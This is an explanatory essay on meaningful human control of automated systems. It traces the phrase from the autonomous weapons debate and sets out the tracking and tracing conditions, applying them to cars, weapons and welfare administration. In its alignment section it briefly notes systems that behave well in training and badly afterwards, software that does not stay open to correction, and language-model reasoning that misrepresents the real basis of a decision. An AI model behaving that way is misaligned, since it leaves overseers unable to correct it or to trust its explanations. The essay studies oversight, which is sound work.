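# Meaningful Human Control Beyond Weapons: Tracking and Tracing in Administration, Strategy and Government

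## Where did the idea of meaningful human control come from?

People have meaningful human control over an automated system when their control keeps them morally responsible for what it does. The phrase comes from the campaign against autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention once launched. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), two philosophers at Delft University of Technology, turned the phrase into a theory with two conditions, tracking and tracing. They built the theory for weapons but meant it for automated systems in general. The worry behind it also arises outside war, since software now helps to recruit staff, diagnose patients and drive cars.

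### A phrase from the weapons debate

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on weapons policy and law, coined the phrase "meaningful human control" in April 2013 in a reply to the British government. A defence minister had just promised the House of Lords that weapons systems would always operate under human control. But in 2011 the Ministry of Defence had written that it would be only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without human approval, and that this would be legal if the system had properly assessed the principles of the law of war. Article 36 compared the two statements in *Killer Robots* (2013) and found the policy confused. Part of the problem is that somebody always sets at least some parameters of a weapon's mission, so on a loose enough reading every weapon is under human control.

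The word "meaningful" was meant to close that loophole. Article 36 asked for control over each individual attack and set out minimum requirements for it. The people planning an attack need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a particular object as a target, and the likely effects. A person must start the attack by a positive act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome. Control stops being meaningful if a weapon goes on to make several attacks that each require a new assessment of the target and context, however carefully someone launched it.

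Seven months later, Article 36 gave the example that people remember in a memorandum for diplomats, *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013). A person presses a "fire" button every time a light comes on and has no other information. Engineers and officials would call this person a "human in the loop" because the system needs their action before it can proceed. Yet the person has no idea what they are firing at, and a relay switch could do the same job. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, later based the whole requirement on two premises: most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever, and pressing a button at a computer's prompting, without understanding, is not control in any substantive sense. The same point has since been made in civilian policy. Crick (2026),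 in *Human rights in the loop*, discusses a September 2026 report in which the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that the mere presence of a person in an automated decision process does not amount to meaningful involvement.

In a contrasting case from Article 36's memorandum, a commander fires a sensor-fused shell over a chosen area. Its sensors search the area for a signature such as the heat of a vehicle engine, and it strikes the first object that matches. Nobody approves the target, which might be a tractor or a school bus rather than a tank. Article 36 did not declare such weapons acceptable, but it pointed out that if the area is small and fixed and the time short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there and weigh the risk to civilians. Someone who acts earlier may therefore have a good deal of control, even though the person who takes the last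 step may have no meaningful control. Much of the later philosophy builds on that observation.

Many states welcomed the phrase "meaningful human control" when they met to discuss autonomous weapons in May 2014, although nobody had defined it. Its appeal was partly diplomatic. *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), says it gave governments a common language whatever their technical knowledge. *Introduction to meaningful human control of artificially intelligent systems* (Abbink, Amoroso et al., 2024) adds that the phrase spared negotiators the intractable task of defining "autonomy" and, unlike a ban, left room for some autonomous functions in weapons.

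The vagueness also caused problems. UNIDIR noticed that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left it unclear what was supposed to be controlled. Some took control to mean that an operator makes every critical decision. Others thought that good design and reliable behaviour could supply enough control without anyone approving each attack. The same weapon can be acceptable under one reading and unacceptable under the other. UNIDIR also cited the analyst Paul Scharre's remark that large numbers of existing, uncontroversial weapons would fail one set of minimum standards proposed in 2014. *Filling the Empty Box*, a commentary published by the European Society of International Law (ESIL), called the requirement "little more than an empty box". Article 36 (2016) replied to such complaints, in effect, that it had only ever offered the phrase as a way to structure the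 debate. That is a fair account of the phrase's history, but it doesn't give engineers a requirement they can build to.

On 21 November 2026, states party to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which these talks are held, agreed in Geneva to "elaborate" a possible accord on autonomous weapons by 2028 (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Around 100 countries had wanted binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, and the agreement doesn't settle whether any rules would be binding (Geo News, *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, 2026).

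### The responsibility gap

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven wanted a theory from which lawmakers could derive rules and engineers could derive design requirements. They started from existing objections to autonomous weapons. Critics said robots could not make the distinctions the law of war requires, such as between combatants and civilians. Some, including the Holy See, said it is wrong in itself to let a machine make life-and-death decisions, however good the machine is. Critics also said that when such a weapon killed the wrong people, there might be nobody to hold responsible.

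This last problem, the responsibility gap, arises when no person meets the conditions for being held responsible for a harm. Suppose a drone that chooses its own targets kills a group of civilians. The commander ordered a lawful mission and could not have foreseen the mistake. The programmers built what the army had specified and did not know where the army would use it. The operator had nothing to decide. Each contributed to the deaths, but none had the knowledge or opportunity that would normally make a person blameworthy, and blaming the drone would be pointless.

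A legislature might try to close this gap by making the commander legally responsible in every case. That can work for compensation, because some forms of liability require only a fairly simple causal link between a person and a harm. Criminal responsibility usually also requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that holding someone who lacked these responsible may be unfair and hard to enforce in court. On their view, the lack of someone to blame stems from a lack of control, so closing the gap means putting people in a position to control the system before anything goes wrong.

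### Why compatibilism

Philosophers had argued about control and responsibility for centuries before the debate extended to robots. They asked in what sense people control their actions if genes, upbringing and brain chemistry cause what they do. Incompatibilists think that people cannot be morally responsible for actions caused in this way. Some of them, called libertarians (in a sense unrelated to politics), hold that people are responsible because they have a special power to act outside the chain of causes. Others, the free will sceptics, accept that actions are caused this way and conclude that nobody is ever morally responsible. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for actions that have such causes, depending on the kind of process that produced the action.

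Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven chose compatibilism largely because the other positions don't help in working out how to keep humans responsible for what machines do. If responsibility rests on a power that only humans have, any decision handed to a machine may be one for which no human is responsible, and there is no point in asking how to design the machine well. If nobody is responsible for anything, autonomous weapons cannot create a responsibility gap that wasn't already there. They also rejected the older compatibilism of Hobbes and Hume, on which an act is free if it comes from the agent's own desires and not from outside force. This condition is too weak, because the acts of a person with a serious mental disorder may also meet it. The button-presser's act meets it too, since nobody forces the person to press the button. Present-day compatibilists also require a capacity for rational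 control, which is closer to what the button-presser lacks.

The choice is more a working assumption than a conviction, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say they take no side in the general debate about responsibility. Some campaigners will dislike that a theory based on this assumption has no answer to the Holy See's objection, which is about whether a machine should ever make such a decision rather than who is responsible for it. The two philosophers accept that a highly autonomous weapon could in principle be under meaningful human control, though they doubt that the weapons of their day were.

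### Guidance control

The theory they borrowed comes from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who published it in 1998. Fischer and Ravizza hold that a person is morally responsible for an action only if they have "guidance control" over it. Guidance control requires the mechanism that led to the action, meaning the process of deciding, to respond to reasons and to be the person's own.

To respond to reasons, the mechanism must be able to recognise strong reasons for or against an action and bring the person to act accordingly, across a sufficiently broad range of circumstances. For example, an agoraphobic person sees from the window that somebody in the street needs help, which they could give without serious risk. They agree that they ought to go out, but their phobia keeps them indoors. People excuse them because their mechanism recognises the reason but fails to turn it into action.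 Fischer and Ravizza consider other situations only to find out what the actual mechanism is disposed to do, much as one learns that a glass is fragile by thinking about what would happen if it fell. They do not require that the person could have brought about any of those situations.

An agent can respond to reasons without owning the mechanism that produces their decisions. Somebody who has been brainwashed, for example, may weigh considerations and change course when the facts change, but another person installed the mechanism, and it serves that other person's reasons. Fischer and Ravizza say that agents make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it. They must see that their decisions have effects in the world and that others may fairly praise or blame them for those effects, and both beliefs must rest on appropriate evidence. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example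 of somebody who settles an important question by tossing a coin. That person cannot blame the coin, because they chose the method knowing it was random.

### Machines as part of the mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza were writing about what goes on inside a single mind. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the mechanism beyond that mind, and everything that follows depends on this step. They propose to regard autonomous systems as part of the decision-making mechanism through which people act. When a commander sends out an autonomous weapon, the mechanism behind the attack is then the commander's deliberation together with the weapon's sensors and software. We can then ask whether this whole mechanism responds to reasons and whether it belongs to anyone.

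The theory also covers institutions, because its object is a socio-technical system, that is, the machine together with the people, rules and institutions around it. Peter Asaro, among others, had insisted that a human operator must decide on each attack close to the time it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda had answered that NATO's targeting procedures can secure enough control even with no operator at that stage, because commanders who follow them will use a weapon only where it behaves as they intend. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that control need not be close to the attack in space or time, and they hold that a suitable system of social and legal rules is itself a necessary part of controlling the weapon. Unlike Roorda, they think nobody may assume that existing procedures are good enough for future weapons.

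To support this step, the two philosophers appeal to a view in cognitive science and the philosophy of mind, associated with Andy Clark and David Chalmers, that the mind extends into the body and the tools a person uses. They do not defend that view against its critics, and they claim only that if autonomous systems count as part of the mechanism, then Fischer and Ravizza's conditions can ground an account of control over them. The coin example offers some independent support, because the coin is outside anybody's head and people already hold the person who tossed it to account for relying on it. But a coin has only one user, and its designer is irrelevant. In Fischer and Ravizza's cases, a single person has the reasons and owns the mechanism. Once the mechanism includes a weapon, a software company, a chain of command and a body of law, the person whose reasons the system follows and the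 person who understands it may be different people. The theory therefore needs a separate condition for each of these relations.

Responsiveness to reasons becomes the tracking condition, which requires the system's behaviour to change as the relevant human moral reasons, and the facts that bear on them, change. Ownership becomes the tracing condition, which requires what the system does to be traceable to at least one person who can understand both what the system is capable of and that they are answerable for what it does. Meaningful human control requires both conditions.

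Neither condition mentions weapons, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven said from the start that both apply more widely. They argued that human control deserves protection wherever basic rights such as life, physical integrity, freedom and privacy are at stake, because a traffic accident, a medical procedure or an abuse of personal data can affect a life as much as a military operation can. They also said that their ideas apply equally to automated decisions based on machine learning. However, the only case they worked through was the self-driving car, which they discussed in a few paragraphs. They suggested that a car should follow the traffic rules and some of the unwritten conventions of the road, but possibly not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them. If a car copes badly with cyclists, a town could give it a separate lane. New training and licences could prepare drivers for the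 tasks they still have to do.

Cars are a fairly easy test case because a public authority has already written down most of the reasons that a car should respond to, and a crash is hard to miss. A welfare office or a ministry is less likely to have either advantage. The handbook that Abbink and colleagues introduced six years later, with both of the original philosophers among its editors, nevertheless covers decision-support systems and care robots as well as vehicles and weapons. Its editors still describe exactly what meaningful human control requires as an open question.

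## When does a system track human reasons?

A system tracks a reason if it would have behaved differently had the reason been different. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) defines tracking in roughly these terms. Because the definition covers situations that may never arise, a record of good results can't settle whether a system meets it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge and used it to define more precisely the responsiveness to reasons that guidance control requires.

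### Nozick's conditionals

Many philosophers once defined knowledge as justified true belief. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven use a tennis match to show why that is not enough. A viewer is watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and goes to make coffee when Federer is close to winning. The viewer returns to see Federer serving at match point, concludes that he is this year's champion and switches off the television. But rain had stopped play, and the BBC was showing the previous year's final, in which Federer beat Nadal. The players later resume, and Federer wins this year's final too. The viewer had a true belief and good grounds for it, but most people would not say that the viewer knew who had won.

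Nozick gave four conditions for a person to know that something, P, is the case:

1. P is true.
2. The person believes P.
3. If P were not true, the person would not believe it.
4. If P were true, the person would believe it.

The viewer fails the third condition. Had Federer lost after the rain, they would still have believed that he won.

The last two conditions are subjunctive conditionals, which begin "if it were the case that". An "if-then" statement in textbook logic, by contrast, counts as true whenever its first half is false. Federer did win, so on the textbook reading "if Federer did not win, the viewer does not believe that he won" is automatically true and tests nothing. The subjunctive version concerns what the viewer would have believed if Federer had lost. A thermometer illustrates what Nozick wanted, since the mercury would stand lower if the room were colder.

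### Facts and reasons

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the conditionals to the tools people use to find things out. Suppose a commander relies on a system to establish whether there are children at a target. The system tracks that fact if two things hold:

- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.
- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.

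A good sensor could pass this test and still leave the commander without control, because the test doesn't cover what the system does with the information. The theory therefore requires dual tracking, in which the system tracks both the morally relevant facts and the relevant people's moral reasons. If the people at the target turn out to be young men carrying explosives, the commander may have a new reason to attack, and the system should respond to that change. *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026), on how people and swarms of machines work together in emergencies, calls these world-tracking and reason-tracking. World-tracking means representing the relevant facts accurately enough for the task, and reason-tracking means responding to the values, purposes and changing instructions of the people responsible.

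A system can fail to track human reasons either because it does not respond to them or because it gets the facts wrong. A drone that identifies every vehicle correctly but keeps attacking after its commander has accepted a ceasefire fails in the first way. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate the second with a story from the Falklands War of 1982. They write that a British ship's automatic defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because Exocets were French and France was an ally, although Argentina had fired this one. The commanders wanted to stop enemy missiles. The system could not act on that reason because it relied on the missile's make, which usually went together with being friendly but did not in this case.

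The story is probably false. A defence minister told the British Parliament that the computers on HMS Sheffield, the destroyer that an Exocet fatally damaged, had worked effectively and that claims of a mistaken "friendly" identification were "without foundation" (Hansard, 1983). A minister has an interest in saying so, but the navy's own board of inquiry also blamed other things, including the crew's failure to act on a warning from another ship and the lack of any close-range defence system on board. The case is still useful as a thought experiment, but it is not evidence that a real weapon failed in this way.

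### Right answers from the wrong property

In a better documented example, according to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a machine-learning system learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It classified new pictures "unfailingly", but turned out to be relying on snow in the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow and the huskies did not, so it would have classified a husky in snow as a wolf. To track the right property, it would have to tell the two animals apart across a wide variety of backgrounds.

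The classifier comes from *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), in which the computer scientists Marco Tulio Ribeiro, Sameer Singh and Carlos Guestrin introduced a method for explaining individual predictions. They deliberately made it bad by training it on 20 pictures chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. They then showed 27 graduate students ten of its answers, eight of which were right. The two errors were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. Ten of the students said they would trust the classifier in the real world, although all 27 had taken a course in machine learning. After the students saw which parts of each picture had led to the answer, only three trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible cue rose from 12 to 25.

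The same problem arises when people judge a system by its score. In an invented example, a benefits office has 1,000 files, 50 of them fraudulent, and buys a tool to find the frauds. The tool flags every file that arrived on paper and no others. Of the paper files, 48 are fraudulent and 10 are honest, so the tool is right about 48 frauds and 940 honest files, or 98.8% of the total. Now suppose people file the same claims differently.

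| How people filed | Frauds flagged (of 50) | Honest files flagged (of 950) | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the example | 48 | 10 | 98.8% |
| All frauds online | 0 | 10 | 94.0% |
| All honest files on paper | 48 | 950 | 4.8% |

The tool would catch no fraudsters if they all filed online, and it would flag every honest claimant if they all filed on paper. Although the tool is accurate, it does not track fraud. A single case is enough to show this. If someone who filed a fraudulent claim on paper had instead filed an honest one on the same form, the tool would still have flagged it, so Nozick's third condition fails.

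The middle row should worry an office that watches only the overall score, because the tool has become useless while that score has fallen by less than five points. A tool that never flagged anything would score 95%.

Every detector relies on some sign of the thing it detects, as a thermometer relies on the expansion of mercury. The important question is how well the link between sign and thing holds up when circumstances change. Suppose the fraudsters use paper because the online form checks their identity. Paper filing would then be linked to fraud for a reason, and the tool would keep catching frauds for a while. But the link would break as soon as the office added an identity check to the paper form, or the fraudsters learned how the tool worked. Whether a system tracks therefore depends partly on which changes its owners ought to expect.

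Even a perfect fraud detector would satisfy only the part of the condition that concerns facts. Suppose that after a flood the office decides not to pursue people whose documents are missing. If the tool keeps sending their files to investigators, it fails to track the office's reasons, even if it detects missing documents accurately.

### Showing that a system tracks

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition requires a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive to the relevant human moral reasons. A system doesn't qualify if nobody can check its responsiveness, even if it happens to respond well. The definition includes no test, but the conditionals suggest one. Testers can change a relevant fact or reason, hold the rest fixed and see whether the behaviour changes. Then they can change something irrelevant, such as the snow or the filing channel, and see whether the behaviour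 stays the same.

Ordinary testing often leaves this out, because the test data come from the same place as the training data and contain the same coincidences. In another experiment, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism in online discussion groups. It got 94.0% right on posts it had not seen. On websites about the same two subjects it got only 57.3%, when guessing would give about 50%, because it had relied on details such as message headers and authors' names. The researchers removed many of these details from a second version, which did worse on the posts (88.6%) but better on the websites (69.0%), so choosing by the score on posts would have meant picking the program that worked less well outside the discussion groups.

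An explanation of a system's answers can help to expose such problems, as it did for the students, but it is weaker evidence than a test with changed inputs. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, points out that a method which builds a second model to explain the first may produce a plausible story instead of the real basis of the decision. A language model's written reasoning can mislead in the same way. Tests with changed inputs are also limited, since testers can try only the changes they think of. A demonstration of tracking therefore covers only some range of circumstances, and somebody has to decide how wide that range should be.

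People also have to decide how often the system must respond correctly, because machine-learning systems are probabilistic and will sometimes be wrong. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a probabilistic system can track provided that it responds to the world satisfactorily. They reject a strict reading of Nozick's conditionals, which might seem to rule out any system that makes a single error. In practice, people may need to set a threshold for how much reliability is enough for a given purpose. They expect a robot in a hospital to respond more reliably to a person's distress than a robot in a shop. *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), which applies the tracking condition to scientific research, also treats control as a continuum.

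The invented benefits office shows why no single threshold suits every use. Suppose it replaces its tool with one that reads the content of each claim. The new tool flags 45 of the 50 frauds and 19 of the 950 honest files, and these numbers stay the same however people file. It is right in 97.6% of cases, slightly less often than the old tool, but it tracks fraud far better. Of the 64 people it flags, 19 are honest, or about 30%. If a flag only means that a caseworker reads the file again, the office might accept this error rate. If a flag stops the payment, 19 honest households lose their income, and the same rate looks much too high. The threshold depends on what the office does with a flag and on how it weighs a missed fraud against a wrongly stopped payment, so someone at the office has to set it, using statistics as a guide.

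### Near and far reasons

The examples so far have each involved one reason, but people usually act for several. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later sorted these reasons using the example of a dual-mode vehicle, a car that can be driven by a person or an autopilot. When the car turns right, the driver may want to turn right, to leave the motorway, to get home and to be well rested for work the next day. Each of these reasons explains the turn. They call the reasons close to the movement proximal and those further away distal.

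In Baum and colleagues' summary, a proximal reason is close in time to the action and narrow in content, like the intention to brake now. Distal reasons are broader and further from the action in time, and include plans, values, role commitments and institutional norms. In *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, Calvert (2025) uses distal reasons to describe why a system adopts a strategy and proximal reasons to describe how it applies that strategy.

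The scale orders reasons by how closely they bear on what the system does, not by their importance or quality. Only the relative order matters. If a vehicle on Mars responded to a driver on Earth after a delay of 14 minutes, "steer away from the crater" would still be a more proximal reason than the plan for the expedition. Different people tend to supply reasons at different distances. The intention to brake is typically the driver's, while the most distal reasons often come from a government or society at large, through laws and shared norms.

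A car can respond well to near (proximal) reasons and miss far (distal) ones. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot hit a lorry that was crossing the road, killing the Tesla's driver. Judged only by the driver's proximal reasons, the car was under control. It was driving itself because he had switched the autopilot on, and it would have stopped if he had braked in time. But he also wanted to arrive safely, and the car failed to respond to that. Its sensors did not recognise the lorry, and it was not designed to cope with a driver who had stopped watching the road. Tesla argued in its defence that the car had warned him several times to take back the wheel. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio suggest that a car could instead slow down and stop in the emergency lane when a driver ignores such warnings.

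They conclude that more human intervention does not always mean more meaningful human control. A car that stopped by itself would have given the driver's own plan more influence over what happened. This is convincing for the crash, but the example is favourable because nearly every driver wants to arrive alive, so engineers can build in that reason without asking anyone. Many distal reasons vary between people or organisations. Human staff learn them through training and conversation, and a machine may have no equivalent way to learn them.

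Mecacci and Santoni de Sio also offer a rule for choosing between reasons. The car should act on a proximal reason only if it doesn't conflict with a more distal one, and it should follow the most proximal reason that passes this test. In their example, Lucy prefers to drive by hand on a foggy night, and the car lets her. When a wreck she hasn't seen blocks the lane, the car steers around it, because her plan to get home safely is more distal than her intention to drive straight on. They present the rule as one possible policy and accept that another might give more weight to the driver's freedom.

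The rule favours the more distal reason, so it works only if the scale includes the right norms. If a driver plans to be home by six but has to brake for a pedestrian, braking is the proximal reason and conflicts with the plan. If these were the only two reasons, the car would drive on under the rule. The rule gives the right answer only because something even more distal, such as the law that protects pedestrians, overrides the plan. How distal a reason is therefore doesn't determine how important it is, and designers have to make sure that the scale includes a norm for every urgent case. Kozlovski raises the related difficulty that a scale with numerical values assumes a common unit for things like justice and speed, which may not exist. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio make the more modest claim that reasons can be ordered, but an order doesn't resolve conflicts between equally distal reasons.

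Researchers have begun to adapt the scale for engineers, mostly for use with cars. Calvert describes an extension that adds the automated vehicle and the surrounding traffic. He also describes how control can improve over time, as designers and regulators deliberately change the system and as drivers get better at working with it through experience and training. Measuring control is harder. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) combines records of how people behave in partly automated cars with how far they feel in control, but it considers only the driver and so omits the distal reasons of designers and lawmakers, which a driver's feeling of control may not reflect at all.

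### Changing the surroundings

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the separate lanes mentioned earlier as a way to meet the tracking condition, because the road is part of the socio-technical system. The car in its own lane still cannot recognise a cyclist, but the car and the lane together respond to the relevant reason, which is that cyclists should not get hurt. A commander who fires a sensor-fused shell only into a small area free of civilians relies on the same idea.

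A written specification can serve a similar purpose. Engineers already define an operational design domain for automated driving, the conditions in which the system is supposed to function. A *moral* operational design domain adds limits on the reasons the system has to handle. In Kozlovski's example, it might forbid a car to drive over lawns except in an emergency, and might also exclude the passenger's reasons for choosing a destination. The car would then take a gambling addict to the casino even though the trip is a bad idea. According to *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, control and responsibility should pass properly to a person when a car leaves its moral domain.

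The closest office equivalent of a separate lane is probably a rule about which cases the software may handle. A benefits office could give it only claims from people with one employer, a fixed address and no disputed facts, and send the rest to caseworkers. It could also let any claimant ask for a caseworker without giving a reason. Such an office might use quite simple software and still respond well to the reasons that matter.

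Separating difficult cases from simple ones is harder in an office than on a road. A kerb keeps cyclists out without anyone having to recognise them, but an office has to recognise a difficult case before it can send it elsewhere, and the difficulty may show only when somebody reads the file closely. If software does the sorting, it also has to track the relevant facts, so the original problem recurs one step earlier. Circumstances can also change after a claim has been classed as simple, for instance when a claimant falls ill or separates from a partner.

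A second danger is that an office may remove information about people's circumstances without changing the circumstances themselves. Suppose it simplifies its form so that every answer fits one of five boxes. The software now receives no unusual cases, and its results may look excellent, but a claimant who looks after a disabled brother has no place on the form to say so. A separate lane protects cyclists by keeping cars away from them, whereas this form only stops the office from hearing about people it may be harming. The redesign secures tracking only if people outside the standard case can turn to staff who can act on what they say.

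### Is tracking the alignment problem under another name?

Kozlovski writes that tracking can be understood as a form of the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act in accordance with human values and intentions. On his account, a system tracks if it can identify the relevant reasons, weigh them and act on their overall balance, and a system that could do this would have solved the alignment problem. A sceptic could conclude that the tracking condition adds nothing, because engineers were already trying to build aligned systems and the condition doesn't explain how to do so.

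Much of this is right. The hardest questions are the same under either name, since someone has to say which reasons are relevant and how much each counts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not claim to answer these questions, and they acknowledge that people who agree on the condition may still disagree about whether a system meets it, because they disagree about the norms it should follow. The concern with what a system would do in new circumstances is not unique to this theory either. Alignment research also deals with systems that behave well in training and badly afterwards.

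Still, the tracking condition applies to the whole socio-technical system, unlike at least some versions of alignment. The machine may contribute little of the intelligence, although Kozlovski's three steps sound like a description of a very capable one. A separate lane or a caseworker who takes the difficult files can improve tracking without any change to the software. Conversely, if an office ran well-behaved software on rules that no longer reflect what the legislature wants, the system as a whole would still fail the condition. This difference matters in practice because a public body can change its procedures this year even if nobody knows how to give software good values.

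Tracking also requires the system to keep responding to people. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a system without dual tracking is not under meaningful human control, even if it efficiently achieves worthy human goals. For example, software might distribute medical supplies fairly by any reasonable standard, but carry on in exactly the same way if the health service found a good reason to change its priorities. It would fail the tracking condition, though it might satisfy someone who judges alignment by results. For people who count openness to correction as part of alignment, alignment and tracking differ only in emphasis.

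A system can also be under meaningful human control and serve bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack anyway. They hold that the weapon meets the tracking condition because it responds to the commander's reasons. This fits awkwardly with a definition that refers to *relevant moral* reasons, and it makes the result depend heavily on whose reasons count. Alignment with human values in general would rule the attack out, whereas meaningful human control is meant to ensure that the commander is responsible if it happens.

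## When does an outcome trace back to a responsible person?

People can be responsible for things they could not control at the time. A drunk driver who hits a pedestrian may have been too impaired to react, so he does not meet the usual conditions for responsibility at the moment of the crash. People blame him anyway, because when he started drinking he was sober and knew that he would drive and might cause a serious accident. Philosophers say his responsibility traces back to that earlier choice. If somebody had tampered with his brakes or drugged his tea, the responsibility would trace back to that person instead.

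Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven built the tracing condition on this idea, which nearly all sides in the debate about free will accept. The drunk driver is a simple case, though, because the same man drank and drove. An automated system usually involves many people, as well as machines that do part of the work, so the two philosophers had to extend tracing to cover both.

### The pilot and the collision-avoidance system

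Modern airliners carry collision-avoidance systems, which coordinate the manoeuvres of aircraft that come dangerously close. In a split-second emergency, pilots defer to the system by default. They can override it, and there are rules about when they should, for example when the other pilot is obviously overriding theirs.

Suppose a pilot with no time to form his own judgement defers to the system, it fails, and the planes collide. In earlier work, Van den Hoven argued that a pilot should check his working environment before he enters it, or have others inspect it, to find out whether it will let him do what he ought to do. If the pilot could have checked but did not, his responsibility for the collision traces back to that omission, much as the driver's traces back to his drinking.

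But no pilot can check everything, so he has to rely on engineers, inspectors, mechanics and administrative staff. If he made the checks anyone could expect of him and the fault lay in the design or maintenance, he is not to blame, and responsibility may trace back to the people who did that work.

Van den Hoven describes the duty to check as a meta-task responsibility, which is a duty to make sure that people are in a position to do their duties. The pilot's task is to avoid a collision, and the meta-task is to make sure that the cockpit allows him to do so. Designers and manufacturers have a matching duty to build systems that users can check without undue difficulty. A supplier that refused to tell its customers how often its software fails would breach this duty even if the software never harmed anyone.

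### Both kinds of understanding in one person

The tracing condition requires at least one person, among those who design, program, operate or deploy the system, who:

- (a) understands, or is in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects its use may have in the world; and
- (b) understands, or is in a position to understand, that others may have legitimate moral reactions towards them because of how the system affects the world and the role they occupy.

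Moral reactions include blame, resentment and demands for an explanation. The same person has to meet (a) and (b) at the same time. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven show why with the example of a weapon whose programmers know its limits very well. The programmers do not feel responsible for its use, because they assume that commanders will take the morally important decisions. The commanders accept that these decisions are theirs, but they have too little training or experience with the weapon and overestimate what it can do. Nobody intends to misuse it. When it kills the wrong people, no individual meets both (a) and (b), although the organisation as a whole had the necessary knowledge and sense of duty.

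Tracing requires one person who both knows about the danger and feels responsible for it, even in organisations that divide the work. This is because tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to assign blame afterwards. Someone who knows about a danger may do nothing if they think it is other people's business, and someone who feels responsible can act only on the dangers they know about. The army could meet this requirement either by teaching the commanders what the weapon cannot do or by telling the programmers that they will have to answer for foreseeable failures in the field.

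The wording of (b) doesn't quite fit the example. The programmers could presumably have worked out that people would blame them, and if so, they were "in a position to understand" this and met (b) without feeling responsible. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives a stricter version, which the programmers clearly don't meet. For each relevant action of the system, at least one person must know enough about the system's capabilities and limitations, be sufficiently aware of their own role, and be able to live up to that role.

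Commanders may find it hard to meet even (a). Dan Saxon, a former prosecutor at the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal, listed what a general would have to consider before using an autonomous weapon. The list includes the weapon's accuracy and explosive power compared with alternatives, whether it can comply with the law in that place, whether staff could switch it off at once, whether the enemy could take over its software, and how well its operators are trained. This is why Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven were unwilling to rely on existing targeting procedures.

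### Accountability, answerability and attributability

A person can be responsible in at least three senses, which Kozlovski illustrates with Herbert, an executive who has the final say over a company's hiring. Herbert rejects an applicant, April, who complains that he turned her down because of her ethnicity. A panel finds him responsible. The panel may mean that he is accountable, in that he knew what he was doing, had control and deserves blame. It may mean that he is answerable, in that he is the person who can explain or justify the decision. Or it may mean that the decision is attributable to him, in that it reflects his own values and so reveals him as someone who discriminates.

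In a second version, from a 2022 paper by Baum and others, Herbert uses a decision-support system, software that recommends or ranks options while a person formally decides. The software is biased against Black women and does not explain its recommendations, but it is accredited and Herbert has good reason to trust it. He rejects April because the software recommends it. Kozlovski concludes that Herbert is responsible in none of the three senses. He was not in a position to know that he was discriminating, he can explain why he followed the software but not why it marked April down, and the decision is not evidence of his values.

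Herbert still made the decision, so the company could truthfully claim that a human had decided. The tracing condition might even hold, because it requires only one suitable person anywhere in the chain. Perhaps an engineer at the supplier knew that the training data were skewed and that people would rightly blame her for the results. But she might be unable to explain to April why the company rejected her in particular. So someone can be accountable for a system's faults without being answerable for any single decision.

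### How much must the person understand?

Kozlovski asks whether it is enough for the responsible person to know how a system typically behaves, or whether they need expert knowledge of its inner logic. The question is deliberately left open so that the theory can fit different uses. Requiring expert knowledge would exclude many systems, since the developers of machine-learning software often cannot fully explain how it reaches its results. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of software that diagnoses disease. The doctor cannot see how it tells a positive case from a negative one, and to a large extent neither can its designers.

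They argue that an explainable algorithm is neither sufficient nor necessary to secure responsibility. It isn't sufficient because a few specialists may be able to explain a system's behaviour only long after the event, too late to prevent anything. It isn't always necessary because if a manager puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour, people can fairly hold the manager culpable for a crash. The manager knew about the risk, even without understanding how the car worked.

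On the most natural reading, (a) requires something between these extremes. It refers to the system's capabilities and effects, which a person can know a good deal about without knowing the mechanism. Doctors have prescribed lithium for decades although nobody fully understands how it works, because trials and experience have shown what it does, at what dose it becomes dangerous and which patients should avoid it. Developers can gain similar knowledge of a model by testing it. Testing is less reassuring for software that performs many different tasks or changes afterwards, because the tests cover less of what it might do.

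Herbert's case suggests that what a person must understand also depends on the kind of responsibility. He would need to know the software's error rates and where it is likely to be biased to be accountable for choosing it. Being answerable to April would also require knowing the actual reasons for her rejection, which general testing cannot provide. An organisation that owes people reasons for individual decisions may therefore have to avoid opaque software that another organisation could use responsibly.

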